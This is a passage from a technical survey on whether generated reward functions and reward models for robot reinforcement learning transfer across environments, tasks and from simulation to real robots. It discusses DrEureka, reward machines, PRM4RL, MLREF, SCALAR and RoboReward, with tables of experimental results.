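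Fu and colleagues call a reward "disentangled" from the dynamics if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics in some range. They prove two results for true rewards that depend only on the state. First, a reward can be disentangled from all possible dynamics only if it also depends only on the state. Second, a state-only reward is disentangled from all possible dynamics if, in the original environment, each action is better or worse than the alternatives by the same amount under that reward as under the true one.

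If two rewards agree on all of those comparisons, they can differ only by a shaping term $\gamma f(s') - f(s)$ (averaged over $s'$ if the outcome of an action is random). Neither reward depends on the action, but the next state does, so $f$ must have the same value in every state the agent could reach next. If enough states share a predecessor to link the whole environment, $f$ is the same everywhere and the two rewards differ by a constant, which affects no decision. *f-IRL* (2020) applies the same proof to a different method of inferring rewards.

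A reward that depends only on the state may not transfer to a new environment. For example, a reward equal to minus the distance to the door at every step sends the agent through the door when it is open. When the door is locked, the agent waits in front of it, because the detour leads farther away. With the door open, this reward has the same best path as the true reward, which is a much weaker condition than ranking every action the same way. A reward search tests only the weaker condition, because it scores the trained policy and doesn't check how the reward ranks the actions that policy avoids.

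Many useful rewards also depend on actions, including the cabinet reward in the first section, which subtracts a penalty for motor effort. With an effort weight of 4, holding the door open earns $3 - 4 \times 0.4 = 1.4$ per step, and gripping the closed door earns 0.8. If a heavier door doubles the effort of holding it open, the reward for doing so drops to −0.2, and the best policy is to grip the handle and stay still, even though the goal and the code are unchanged.

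Leaving actions out can also lower scores when the environment stays the same. In a separate test of this kind, Fu and colleagues imitated an expert on a two-legged running robot called the half-cheetah. The version that could use actions scored 1,839.8, and the state-only version scored 891.9. The gap was much smaller on the ant, where the scores were 1,238.6 and 1,089.3.

### Treating the reward as evidence

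Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a written reward is evidence about what the designer wants, but good evidence only about the environments the designer had in mind. In their example, a robot has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The designer never thinks of lava, so the reward contains no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through it.

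Their method, inverse reward design, works backwards from the written reward to the intentions that could have produced it. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

$\tilde w$ stands for the weights the designer wrote, and $w^*$ for the weights that would express what the designer wants. $\tilde M$ is the training environment, and $\phi(\xi)$ counts the features of the path $\xi$ that an agent takes there when it follows the written reward, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. $\beta$ sets how competent the method assumes the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intention. If two intentions lead to the same behaviour in training, the method assigns them about the same probability, even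 though the designer wrote down only one.

The agent can then plan cautiously. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to do this, including choosing the plan with the best worst case. In the corridor, the designer may want everything the reward function rewards, including the bonuses, or may only want the agent in the room. With the door open, the agent takes the same path on both readings. With the door locked, hovering is worth 6.16 on the first reading and 0 on the second, while the detour is worth 3.14 on both. The detour has the better worst case, so a cautious agent takes it.

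Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in grid worlds, where it did much better than following the reward literally. Scaling it up is difficult because the exact calculation requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. For a robot policy, each problem would require a separate training run, and reusing the reward was supposed to avoid that extra training. An agent that avoids whatever its designer didn't foresee will also avoid new things that are harmless.

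### Direct tests with generated rewards

The theory gives reasons for doubt, but it doesn't establish how often generated rewards fail in practice. *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test. Its system, MoVLR, writes rewards for a simulated human body with 206 joints and 700 muscles. A vision-language model describes what is wrong in a video of the body trying to walk, and a language model revises the reward code. The resulting reward is a weighted sum of terms such as forward speed, balance and the height of the centre of mass.

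The researchers took the rewards MoVLR had produced for walking on flat ground and used them unchanged in three other conditions. For comparison, they had MoVLR design rewards for each condition separately. The table gives the distance walked in ten seconds.

| Condition | Flat-ground reward, reused (metres) | Reward made for the condition (metres) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough ground | 2.41 | 2.76 | −13% |
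| Slopes | 1.99 | 2.25 | −12% |
| Weakened leg muscles | 5.12 | 4.80 | +7% |

This tests only the reward, because MoVLR has no trained policy to carry over. A planner works out the movements afresh each time from the reward and the simulated physics. With no policy to train, a full search takes about two hours, which is short by the standards of this field. Reusing the flat-ground reward would have saved those two hours and reduced the distance by about an eighth at most.

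With weakened muscles, the flat-ground reward beat the reward made for that body by 0.32 metres. A perfect search would have found a reward at least as good as the flat-ground one, so the search for the weakened body fell short by at least that much. The losses on rough ground and slopes were 0.35 and 0.26 metres, so they could also come from luck in the search rather than from the change of environment. The test is good evidence that the flat-ground rewards still worked, but weak evidence about how much they lost.

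These changes were also fairly mild. The goal was still to walk forward, and the way to do it was still to walk upright, so none of the changes resembled the locked door. A slope can alter what a reward term measures, because the centre of mass rises with the ground, but apparently not enough to stop the body from walking.

Other direct tests are hard to find, and each covers a different kind of change.

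**Learning algorithms.** Soedarmadji and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy on a bottle-pouring reward that MoVLR had developed with the planner. The policy completed the task without further tuning, though they report no success rate. This single success is encouraging, but in Booth and colleagues' grid experiments, a reward's rank with one algorithm barely predicted its rank with another.

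**Robot bodies.** Most generated reward code names parts of a particular body, such as the palm or the fingertips, so it may not run on another one. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots, describes one group that gave up on reward code, arguing that generated rewards carry over poorly between skills and bodies. The group instead has the model write reference movements for the robot to imitate. MoVLR also worked for a simulated ostrich, but with rewards made for the ostrich. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024), a learned visual reward did carry over from one robot arm to another, but it was a reward model, not code.

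*RESET* (2026) provides indirect evidence about what transfers between robots. An agent writes control programs for a robot and improves them through practice in a simulated world that comes with a success criterion. *RESET* took the worlds and criteria made with one robot for eight tasks and reused them with three others. A two-armed Franka robot ended up with skill functions that were 94.5% identical to another robot's. For the humanoid Unitree G1, the agent had to write 86.7% of the skills from scratch, yet the robot still succeeded 77% of the time on average. The success criteria worked for all of them. This fits the theory, because a rule such as "the mug is in the box" describes the objects, not the robot. It suggests that the sparse part of a reward transfers to a new robot more easily than the dense part, which unfortunately is the part that takes work to design.

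Changing what the agent observes doesn't affect the reward, as long as the reward can still be computed. *Reward as Observation* (2026) uses this fact to train a policy whose only inputs are its past rewards and actions. After training on a two-dimensional, top-down car-racing game, the policy could drive in a three-dimensional version with the same dynamics without further training. It then served as a teacher for a policy that used the new images.

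Researchers do not appear to have published any test of reward code generated in one simulator and reused for training in another. Ma and colleagues ran a new reward search when they moved Eureka to MuJoCo, and HARBOR's agents wrote new rewards in each of four simulators.

The gap in the evidence reflects how researchers think about transfer. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reviews 232 works and sorts what robots reuse into five kinds, none of which is rewards: data, representations, policies and their parameters, models and simulators, and task conditioning (instructions or goals given to a fixed model).

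### Getting out of the simulator

For robot builders, the most important change of environment is from simulation to the real world. Simulators get friction, motor delays and contact slightly wrong, and a policy can come to depend on these errors. The standard remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulated physics between training attempts so that the policy has to work under many conditions and, with luck, will also work under the real ones.

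The ranges are hard to choose. The real world may fall outside ranges that are too narrow, while ranges that are too wide force the policy to handle conditions no robot will meet, so it moves too cautiously or never learns. Randomisation is also not always enough. He and Xu describe a 2018 project on a four-legged robot in which the engineers first had to build a better model of the motors.

In 2024, Ma, Liang and colleagues, in *DrEureka*, extended Eureka to this problem. Their system chooses a reward $R$ and a distribution of physics settings $\mathcal{T}$ together, and the goal is the best performance in the real environment $M^*$:

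$$\max_{\mathcal{T},\,R}\; F_{M^*}\big(\mathcal{A}(M, \mathcal{T}, R)\big)$$

Training still takes place in the simulator $M$. Searching over rewards and physics together would take too much computation, so DrEureka splits the work into three steps.

Eureka picks the reward that scores best in simulation, where a policy can often score higher by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally. Its search therefore tends to discard rewards with safety terms. DrEureka adds a few sentences of safety instructions to the task description. For the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, they specify steady running at 2 metres per second, with the torso level and about 0.34 metres above the ground, smooth leg movements, and joints kept away from their limits.

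GPT-4 responded with a reward that multiplies its terms instead of adding them:

$$R = e^{-|v-2|}\; e^{-5|h-0.34|}\; e^{-5u}\; L\; e^{-0.1c}$$

The variables are the forward speed $v$, the torso's height $h$, its tilt $u$, and the change $c$ in the motor commands since the last step. $L$ is 0 if any joint is past its limit and 1 otherwise. The reward is a product, so speed cannot make up for bad posture. A robot that runs at the right speed with its torso 0.2 metres too low gets only 37% of the reward it would get at the right height. The human-written reward for the same task is a sum of 12 terms.

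DrEureka trains a policy with this reward under the simulator's default physics. It then changes one setting at a time, such as friction or motor strength, and runs the same policy again. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds become the limits for that setting. This test takes little computing because the policy isn't retrained.

GPT-4 receives these limits, chooses which settings to randomise, and gives a range and a reason for each. The table shows part of one set of choices for the Go1.

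| Setting | Values tried | Limits from the test | GPT-4's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Bounciness of contacts | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Motor strength (1 = normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Speed of sideways pushes | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Change in gravity | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

GPT-4 halved the range for bounciness because the task did not involve bouncing, and kept a small variation in gravity to represent gentle slopes. The test never combines settings, which is a weakness because a robot that copes with weak motors or a heavy load alone may still fail when it has both.

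GPT-4 produced 16 sets of ranges for each robot. The researchers trained policies with every set and tested them all on the real robot.

### What happened on the real robot

The Go1 ran along a five-metre track in the laboratory. The table gives its average forward speed with different combinations of reward and randomisation.

| Reward | Randomisation ranges | Real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Eureka | None | 0.00 |
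| DrEureka | None | 1.21 |
| DrEureka | Random picks within the tested limits | 0.98 |
| DrEureka | Human-designed | 1.35 |
| DrEureka | The full tested limits | 1.43 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's, average of 16 | 1.66 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's, best of 16 | 1.83 |
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 |

The plain Eureka reward was written without the safety instruction. Without randomisation, its policy reached 1.83 metres per second in simulation, compared with 1.70 for DrEureka's. (The best speed on the real robot was also 1.83, by coincidence.) But the Eureka policy ran with three feet and a hip dragging along the ground, and the real robot fell on its face at the starting line. Selecting rewards by simulated score alone would have favoured the one that failed on the real robot.

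The safety instruction alone raised the robot's real-world speed from 0 to 1.21, a bigger gain than any that randomisation added later. It is also the part with the most human knowledge, including the right height for the torso. For another task, the prompt even included a suggested scale for the penalty on motor forces. The paper describes the process as running without human supervision, which is a fair description of the search but omits what people put into the prompt.

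The table also shows how much the reward and the randomisation ranges each contributed. With the same human-designed ranges, DrEureka's reward gave 1.35 and the human reward 1.32, which is no real difference. Replacing the human ranges with GPT-4's raised the average to 1.66. So most of DrEureka's advantage over the human design came from the randomisation rather than the reward. The comparison is a little unfair to the human design, which trained one policy for a whole range of speeds. However, Ma and colleagues kept the training settings that the human designers had tuned, which should favour the human design.

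GPT-4 helped only when combined with the survival test. When it chose ranges without the test's limits, the average speed was 0.09, because 15 of the 16 policies moved so violently that they were unsafe, and many triggered the robot's power cut-off. Picking ranges at random within the limits worked worse than no randomisation.

The best-of-16 figure needs the same caution as other best-of-many results, since the researchers found the winner by running all 16 policies on the robot. They acknowledge that they cannot identify it in simulation, because each policy trains under its own physics. A user who can test only one policy should expect a result closer to 1.66.

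Ma and colleagues tried two more tasks. In one, a robot hand had to turn a cube as far as possible in 20 seconds without seeing it. The best DrEureka policy turned it 9.39 radians, about one and a half turns, compared with 3.24 for the human-designed policy. The average DrEureka policy reached 4.67 radians but held the cube for only 16.3 of the 20 seconds, whereas the human-designed policy never dropped it.

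In the other task, which was new, the Go1 had to balance on a yoga ball. It stayed on for 15.4 seconds on average in the laboratory, with a person holding a level leash to keep it within a safe area, and for more than four minutes in outdoor runs over grass, pavement and wooden bridges. The simulator could only represent the ball as a rigid sphere, and the prompt for GPT-4 included a warning about this. The simulation also used a model of the Go1's motors that earlier researchers had fitted to recordings from the real robot, so people had already done part of the work of matching the simulation to the robot. The project page, *Language Model Guided Sim-To-Real Transfer* (2024), includes videos of the robot falling off and suggests giving such failures to the language model as feedback, which DrEureka did not do.

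### Later work on real robots

Few systems have followed DrEureka in generating both the reward and the randomisation ranges. The survey by Li, Luo and colleagues names two, HARBOR and AURA, and reports how HARBOR's policies did on real robots in ten trials of each of four tasks. Policies trained in IsaacLab, ManiSkill and Genesis succeeded four to nine times out of ten. Those trained in MJLab succeeded at most twice, and most of them had already been weak in simulation. These results show that the choice of simulator can determine whether automated training produces policies that work on a real robot. They don't show whether any one reward would have worked in all four simulators, because HARBOR wrote a separate reward in each.

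*Text2Touch* (2025) applied generated rewards to a harder problem, a robot hand that turns objects using its sense of touch. Eureka's original prompt often produced broken code because the environment has more than 70 variables, while Eureka's examples have about ten. Listing every variable and its type in the prompt reduced these errors. Full training takes eight billion steps, too many to repeat for every candidate reward, so the search used shorter runs. The resulting policies then went through a sim-to-real process.

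Other projects generate more of the training setup. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey by Jena and colleagues, describes Eurekaverse, in which a language model writes a series of increasingly difficult terrains and a simulated robot learns parkour skills on them that carry over to a real one. In AnyTask, which Li, Luo and colleagues cover, a model writes each task's reset code, success check, reward and a scripted policy. Policies trained on the resulting data succeeded 44% of the time on eight real tasks with no real-world training.

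### The policy crosses over, but the reward stays behind

In all of these projects, the policy moves to the real robot, while the reward is used only in the simulator. DrEureka measured the Go1's speed on the track, but the robot never computed its reward. It would have had trouble doing so, because the reward depends on forward speed and torso height. The simulator provides both exactly, but the robot's inputs are its joint positions and velocities, the direction of gravity and its recent history.

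DrEureka therefore shows that a generated reward can train a policy that works in the real world. It doesn't show that the reward would still favour the right behaviour if someone used it to continue training on the robot. A policy might transfer well because of good randomisation even though its reward would favour the wrong behaviour under real friction, and a policy trained with a sound reward might fail for lack of randomisation. Surveys tend to blur this distinction between transferring a policy and transferring a reward. For example, *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) lists reward design by language models among the techniques for crossing the sim-to-real gap and names CARD as an example, but Sun and colleagues evaluated CARD on simulated benchmarks.

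*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) comes closest to testing a reward itself on real hardware. People remotely operated a robot through three tasks (picking up a cube, lifting a pot and using scissors), sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. The researchers then ran the generated reward code on the recorded movements. A reward that suits the real world should give a success more per step than a failure, and the generated rewards did so in about 96.5% of success-failure pairs.

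This is evidence that the code can interpret real movements, which may differ from simulated ones in speed and smoothness. But as with CARD's test, a reward can pass even if it gives a higher total for hovering near the goal than for reaching it. Human operators don't try to exploit such loopholes, so their recordings are unlikely to show any. Training a policy would tend to expose them, but the researchers left that step out to avoid the risk to the hardware.

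## Can parts of a reward be reused for the next task?

Reusing a whole reward is risky when the environment changes, so most systems start a new search for every task. The review *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* objects that this replaces human trial and error with machine trial and error. An engineer who had already written a reward for opening doors would at least copy the part that brings the gripper to the handle. Several newer systems divide the reward into parts that could, in principle, be reused.

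### A reward with visible stages

A learning algorithm normally receives only the number that a reward function returns, not the steps that produced it. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) proposed a format that gives the algorithm access to those steps. A reward machine is a small diagram that shows a task's stages, the events that move the agent between them, and the reward for each move.

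Suppose an agent on a grid has to fetch a key, open a locked door and reach a green square behind it:

$$u_0 \xrightarrow{\text{has key: } +0.2} u_1 \xrightarrow{\text{door open: } +0.3} u_2 \xrightarrow{\text{at square: } +1} u_3$$

Another arrow leads from $u_1$ back to $u_0$ if the agent drops the key, with a reward of −0.2. Without this penalty, the agent could repeatedly earn 0.2 by dropping the key and picking it up again.

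At every step, an event detector (formally, a labelling function) checks which events are true. As *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) defines it, the machine then moves from stage $u$ to stage $u' = \delta(u, L)$, where $L$ is the set of true events, and returns the reward $R(u, u')$. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) points out that the detector has to preserve enough information to determine the reward. If only one of two keys fits the door and the detector reports only "has key", no machine can reward picking up the right key without also rewarding the wrong one.

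The table shows which parts of the machine survive two changes to the task.

| Stage | New goal: pick up a box behind the door | New layout: the door is already open |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key | Keep | Remove |
| Open the door | Keep | Remove |
| Reach the square | Replace with "has box" | Keep |

A new goal needs one new arrow. The new layout is riskier because the old machine still runs and rewards the agent for fetching a key it doesn't need. Suppose the environment also gives its own reward of 1 for reaching the square. An agent that walks straight there earns 1, but one that fetches the key first earns 2.5 before discounting, so training would favour the detour.

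### Machines written by a model

In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), a foundation model (a large pretrained model, here GPT-4o) writes the machine, including the one in the example above. One copy of the model drafts it from a description and an image of the environment, and another criticises the draft. The model also writes the event detectors as short Python functions. ARM-FM does not choose between candidates by training a policy on each, so a new task requires some model calls and the training of one policy. That partly answers the review's objection even if nothing carries over from earlier tasks.

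On three hard grid puzzles with several keys, doors or obstacles, agents trained with these machines earned nearly the maximum reward, while the comparison methods learned nothing. In a Minecraft-like 3D world, an agent learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. On most of the tasks in the robot benchmark Meta-World, the machines led to higher success rates than a sparse reward. Creus Castanyer and colleagues did not compare the machines with Meta-World's own dense rewards.

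People still helped with three of the seven sets of tasks. On one grid puzzle, the model's rewards didn't cover the possibility that the agent might drop the key. On another, a person suggested rewarding progress such as entering new rooms. On the Meta-World robot tasks, the robots learned to grasp the object and then hold it in place, so a person rescaled the rewards, which means the weights were still chosen by hand.

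The paper gives a single machine for Meta-World, which appears to have been used for all five tasks in the main comparison, from placing a puck on a shelf to pushing a box with a stick. If so, a reward was reused across tasks. This is possible because the machine's events are general: the gripper is near the object, the robot has grasped it, the object is near the goal, and the task is complete.

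That machine has a loophole, however. Approaching the object earns 0.2 and grasping it earns 0.4, but dropping it subtracts only 0.4 and returns the machine to its first stage, so each round earns a net 0.2. Fifteen rounds earn 3.0, more than the 2.9 that the machine gives for completing the task (ignoring discounting and the environment's own reward). Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that their machines preserve the best policy as long as no loop has a positive total. They state that all their machines meet this condition, but this one, at least as printed, does not. Robots trained with it did learn to complete tasks, so they did not always exploit the loophole. Anyone can check a reward machine for such loops by adding a few numbers, but checking a reward made of exponentials is much harder.

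### Progress within a stage

A reward machine of this kind gives nothing between events, so a robot arm may still have to find the object by chance. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, fill this gap. (They are not the group that built ORSO.) Their system, PRM4RL, has GPT-4o divide a task into short subtasks, such as "move to object", "grasp object", "move to goal" and "release object". The model then writes one function that identifies the current subtask and another, $\Phi(s)$, that measures overall progress as the number of completed subtasks plus the completed fraction of the current one. The reward is

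$$r = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + b\,\mathbb{1}[\text{success}],$$

where $b$ is a bonus for completing the task. This is potential-based shaping, with a language model supplying the potential.

PRM4RL uses one model response per task and no search. On two of the hardest tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, its policies succeeded nearly every time, while the comparison methods succeeded less than 15% of the time.

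The form of the reward also limits the effect of mistakes in the generated code. In the paper's pick-and-place example, the progress function exceeds 2 as the object nears the goal but drops to 1 when the task is complete. If progress itself were the reward, the robot would earn more per step by holding the object just short of the goal. With potential-based shaping, only the starting and final potentials count, so over a 500-step episode with $\gamma = 0.99$, the mistake lowers a successful policy's return by only about 0.02. When Zhang and colleagues used progress directly as the reward, the robot's total reward kept rising while its success rate fell. A mistake like this one would produce that pattern, though they do not identify the cause.

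### Reusing reward terms

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats each term of a reward as a separate module with a name, a list of inputs and a plain-language description. A language model first writes a pool of four to six modules, then adds, removes, repairs or rewrites modules in later rounds. The reward is a weighted sum of up to five of them. Each round, the system tries three versions of the pool and merges the best modules from the versions that perform well. If all three perform badly, it returns to the previous pool.

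The published algorithm does not reuse modules from one task in the next. It starts every search with an empty pool, and the model writes the first modules using that task's description and code. The paper calls the pool a "persistent repository", but the modules persist only across the nine rounds of one search.

The benefit is uneven even within a search. Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and RF-Agent on 17 tasks, giving each method about 80 candidate rewards per task. MLREF had the highest average but the best result on only six tasks. On the ten two-handed tasks, it averaged 0.708 to Eureka's 0.664. All of that lead came from stacking blocks and an underarm lift. Eureka was slightly ahead on the other eight (0.744 against 0.730). Removing the pool lowered the block-stacking score from 0.313 to 0.085 and the ant's score from 12.47 to 11.51, but made no difference to unscrewing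 a bottle cap.

MLREF bases half of each module's weight on how closely its value tracked the task score during training. This is an imperfect guide, because when a humanoid learns to run, a term for upright posture will probably rise along with the humanoid's speed, whether or not that term helped.

A natural next step would be a library of modules shared between tasks, which Liu and colleagues did not test. A language model could search the module descriptions for relevant ones.

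### Reusing trained skills

An agent can also keep the behaviour it learned from a reward. ARM-FM and PRM4RL both make this easier by giving the policy a description of its current stage. They convert the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar phrases. The embeddings of "pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" are close, so the policy can apply what it learned from one to the other.

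On another grid benchmark, ARM-FM trained one policy on up to ten tasks at once. The policy did well only when it received both the machine's rewards and the stage descriptions. Creus Castanver and colleagues then trained a policy on two tasks and gave it a new machine for a third task that combined familiar steps, such as picking up a blue key and standing beside a blue pyramid. The policy solved the third task without further training. They present this as a demonstration within one domain and do not report a success rate over many new tasks.

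Zhang and colleagues measured such transfer on Meta-World. They trained a policy to turn on a tap and tested it on closing a drawer, pressing a button and operating a coffee machine. They trained another policy to pick up and place an object, and tested it on four other tasks. Performance fell on the unseen tasks for every method compared, but least for PRM4RL. PRM4RL's performance fell much further without the subtask descriptions.

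In both systems, the policy transfers, but the model still has to write new code to track the stages of each new task.

*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and builds a library of separately trained skills. Its agent plays Craftax, a survival game about gathering materials and making tools. GPT-5 reads the game's manual and proposes skills, each with preconditions (what must be true before it starts) and effects (what it produces and uses up). Making an iron pickaxe, for example, requires a crafting table, a furnace, a stone pickaxe, wood, coal and iron. A planner orders the skills, and reinforcement learning trains a policy for each one with a reward that GPT-5 writes as code.

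After a billion steps of training, SCALAR collected a diamond in 88.2% of attempts on the simpler version of the game, compared with 46.9% for the best standard method. On the harder version, it reached the Gnomish Mines in 9.1% of attempts, and the standard methods never did. Those methods received rewards for all the game's achievements, not just the ones needed for the target, so the comparison favours SCALAR. But SCALAR entered the dungeon less often than the standard methods (58.4% against 96.5% for the best). Zabounidis and colleagues explain that it had less practice at fighting because it had skipped fights the plan did not require.

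SCALAR reuses each skill many times on the way to one goal, since nearly everything starts with collecting wood. SCALAR suggests that its skill library could also serve new goals, but the published algorithm begins with no trained skills, and the experiments do not apply a library trained for one goal to a different goal.

### When names or numbers change

Zabounidis and colleagues tested SCALAR with changed game recipes. The table shows how often it collected a diamond. The last column gives the results when GPT-5 examined records of attempts made after the change and corrected the skills' preconditions.

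| Change to the game | Original preconditions | Corrected preconditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Iron pickaxe needs 2 iron instead of 1 | 5.4% | 86.1% |
| Iron pickaxe needs 2 wood | 61.0% | 81.8% |
| Crafting table needs 3 wood instead of 2 | 0.7% | 86.7% |

The goal of each skill stayed the same. A reward for obtaining an iron pickaxe is still correct when the pickaxe requires more iron, but a plan that supplies too little iron fails. Because the reward and the plan were separate, GPT-5 could repair the plan by changing a number. It had already adjusted its first plan for the diamond this way before any recipe changed, because that plan called for 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron when 9, 5 and 1 were enough.

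Reuse works only for quantities the system can already express. People had to supply a symbolic description of the game's state, with a fixed vocabulary for materials, tools and places, so a new kind of material would need a new word.

The table shows that the other systems depend on names in a similar way. None of the three papers tested these changes, so the last two columns are inferences from how the code is written.

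| System | What people supply | If a variable is renamed | If the number of objects changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARM-FM | A list of the environment's variables and object types | Event detectors need rewriting | Detectors may respond to the wrong object |
| MLREF | The environment's code and a task metric | Modules need rewriting | Modules may ignore the new objects |
| PRM4RL | An expert's description of the environment in Python | Progress function needs rewriting | The description needs new entries |

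ARM-FM's printed detectors show how such code can go wrong. The one for the key-and-door puzzle is triggered by any open door on the grid. If a second door stood open elsewhere, the agent would earn 0.3 right after picking up the key, and then nothing for opening the door that blocked its way. In a puzzle with two locked doors, the detectors check for a yellow key and a red key, so they would fail if the colours changed. Another detector for the same puzzle defines the goal room as the five leftmost columns, so it would fail if the room moved. Some code does carry over unchanged, such as the test for holding a key, which is identical in two of the puzzles although GPT-4o wrote it separately for each.

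The review recommends describing relations between kinds of objects instead of naming particular objects. For the puzzles, a detector could check whether the agent holds a key that matches the nearest locked door. That rule would still work if the colours changed or a door were added, as long as the environment still provided a way to determine which key matches.

Another approach detects events from images rather than from variables. In *RM-VLM* (2026), a language model writes one list of events for a set of tasks, then builds each task's reward machine from that list and from smaller machines for its subtasks. A vision-language model labels when each event occurs in recorded attempts. Tasks can therefore share events, and nobody has to write a detector for each event. However, the vision-language model can mislabel events, so *RM-VLM* treats its labels as noisy.

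## Can one reward model score tasks it has never seen?

In a simulator, reward code can read a drawer's position directly, but a real kitchen drawer has no sensor. A reward model instead takes video from a camera and a written goal, such as "open the drawer", and returns a score. Many researchers are now trying to build one model that can do this for new goals, which is meaning (c) of "generalises". *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods.

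### From matching images to ordering frames

Early methods used CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image $o$ and a text $\ell$ into two lists of numbers, $f(o)$ and $g(\ell)$, which point in similar directions when the text fits the image. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$r = \frac{f(o)\cdot g(\ell)}{\|f(o)\|\,\|g(\ell)\|}$$

This method needs no robot data, but it compares the whole image with the whole text. Pictures of the same robot at a closed drawer and at an open one differ only in a small area, and both fit "open the drawer" fairly well.

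GVL (2024) shows a general vision-language model some frames from a video and asks how complete the task is in each one, rather than measuring similarity. It shuffles the frames first, because if they came in order, the model could answer with steadily rising numbers whatever the robot was doing. GVL then puts the answers back in the video's order.

The usual test of such scores measures the correlation between each frame's score and its time in videos of successful attempts. A good reward model should do well on this test, but so would a score that simply rises with time, whether or not it responds when the robot stalls or drops something. In their survey, Liang and colleagues make this objection to much of the field's evidence.

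ReWiND (2025) trains a small network on robot videos. The network needs examples of failure, but most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. ReWiND therefore creates failures by playing part of a successful video backwards, so that the gripper reaches a handle and then retreats, for example. The target score falls as the gripper retreats.

Robo-Dopamine (2025) compares two moments, "before" and "after", and outputs a signed number $h$ between −1 and 1. Positive values cover a share of the remaining distance to the goal, and negative values undo a share of the progress so far:

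$$p' = \begin{cases} p + h\,(1-p) & \text{if } h \ge 0 \\ p + h\,p & \text{if } h < 0 \end{cases}$$

From a progress of 0.6, a step of 0.5 covers half the distance to 1 and leads to 0.8, while a step of −0.5 covers half the distance to 0 and leads to 0.3, so progress always stays between 0 and 1. However, for each task, Robo-Dopamine also needs a picture of the finished state and fine-tuning on one demonstration.

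### RoboReward: turning successes into failures

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026; not the group that tested the students' cabinet rewards) trained a model to grade complete attempts from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). They chose five grades after policies in a simulation experiment learned faster from a reward model that estimated progress than from one that only judged success or failure.

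Most of their videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 robot bodies. They created failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot should get a 1 if the instruction is "clean the pot", but partial credit if the instruction is to put the pepper on the shelf, because the robot did move the pepper. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, described each video and planned a set of instructions for the grades 1 to 4. Another language model wrote the instructions, and GPT-5 mini then rejected any that didn't fit their grade. The researchers also cut successful videos short to create attempts that stop partway.

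Natural failures came from RoboArena, a project in which people watch robots attempt tasks and score their progress. The final training set has 45,072 examples, 7,337 of them from RoboArena. Lee and colleagues used this set to fine-tune the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model.

### Twenty-two models on one test

The test set has 2,831 videos from 23 datasets. Lee and colleagues gave the same videos and instructions to 22 models, including two of their own, and measured each model's average error, meaning how far its grades were from the correct ones. If all five grades were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2. Four of the 22 models did worse than that. The table shows a selection of the results.

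| Rank | Model | Average error, all datasets | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

GPT-5 mini's second place, ahead of the larger GPT-5, is suspicious because GPT-5 mini helped make the altered examples and filtered out those whose grades failed its check. A person then checked every test example, but could read GPT-5 mini's explanation of why the grade was right. On RoboArena, where people gave the scores, GPT-5 mini ranks fifth.

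Fine-tuning the 8B model cut its error by 26% on the Open X-Embodiment datasets, where most failures are artificial and made in the same way as the training examples, but by only 9% on RoboArena. In a separate experiment with the 4B model, leaving all the artificial failures out of the training data made no real difference to the error on RoboArena (0.797 without them, 0.806 with them), though the error over all datasets rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

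Accuracy also varied a lot between datasets. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of two arms handling a towel. On three of the 23 datasets, including the towel videos, it did worse than the same model before fine-tuning.

The test tasks are new in a limited sense. Lee and colleagues made sure that no task description appears in both the training and the test data, but every dataset in the test also supplied training examples, so the robots, rooms and camera positions are mostly the same as in training. The other 20 models all date from 2025, so their errors don't show how current models would perform.

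### Robometer: learning from comparisons

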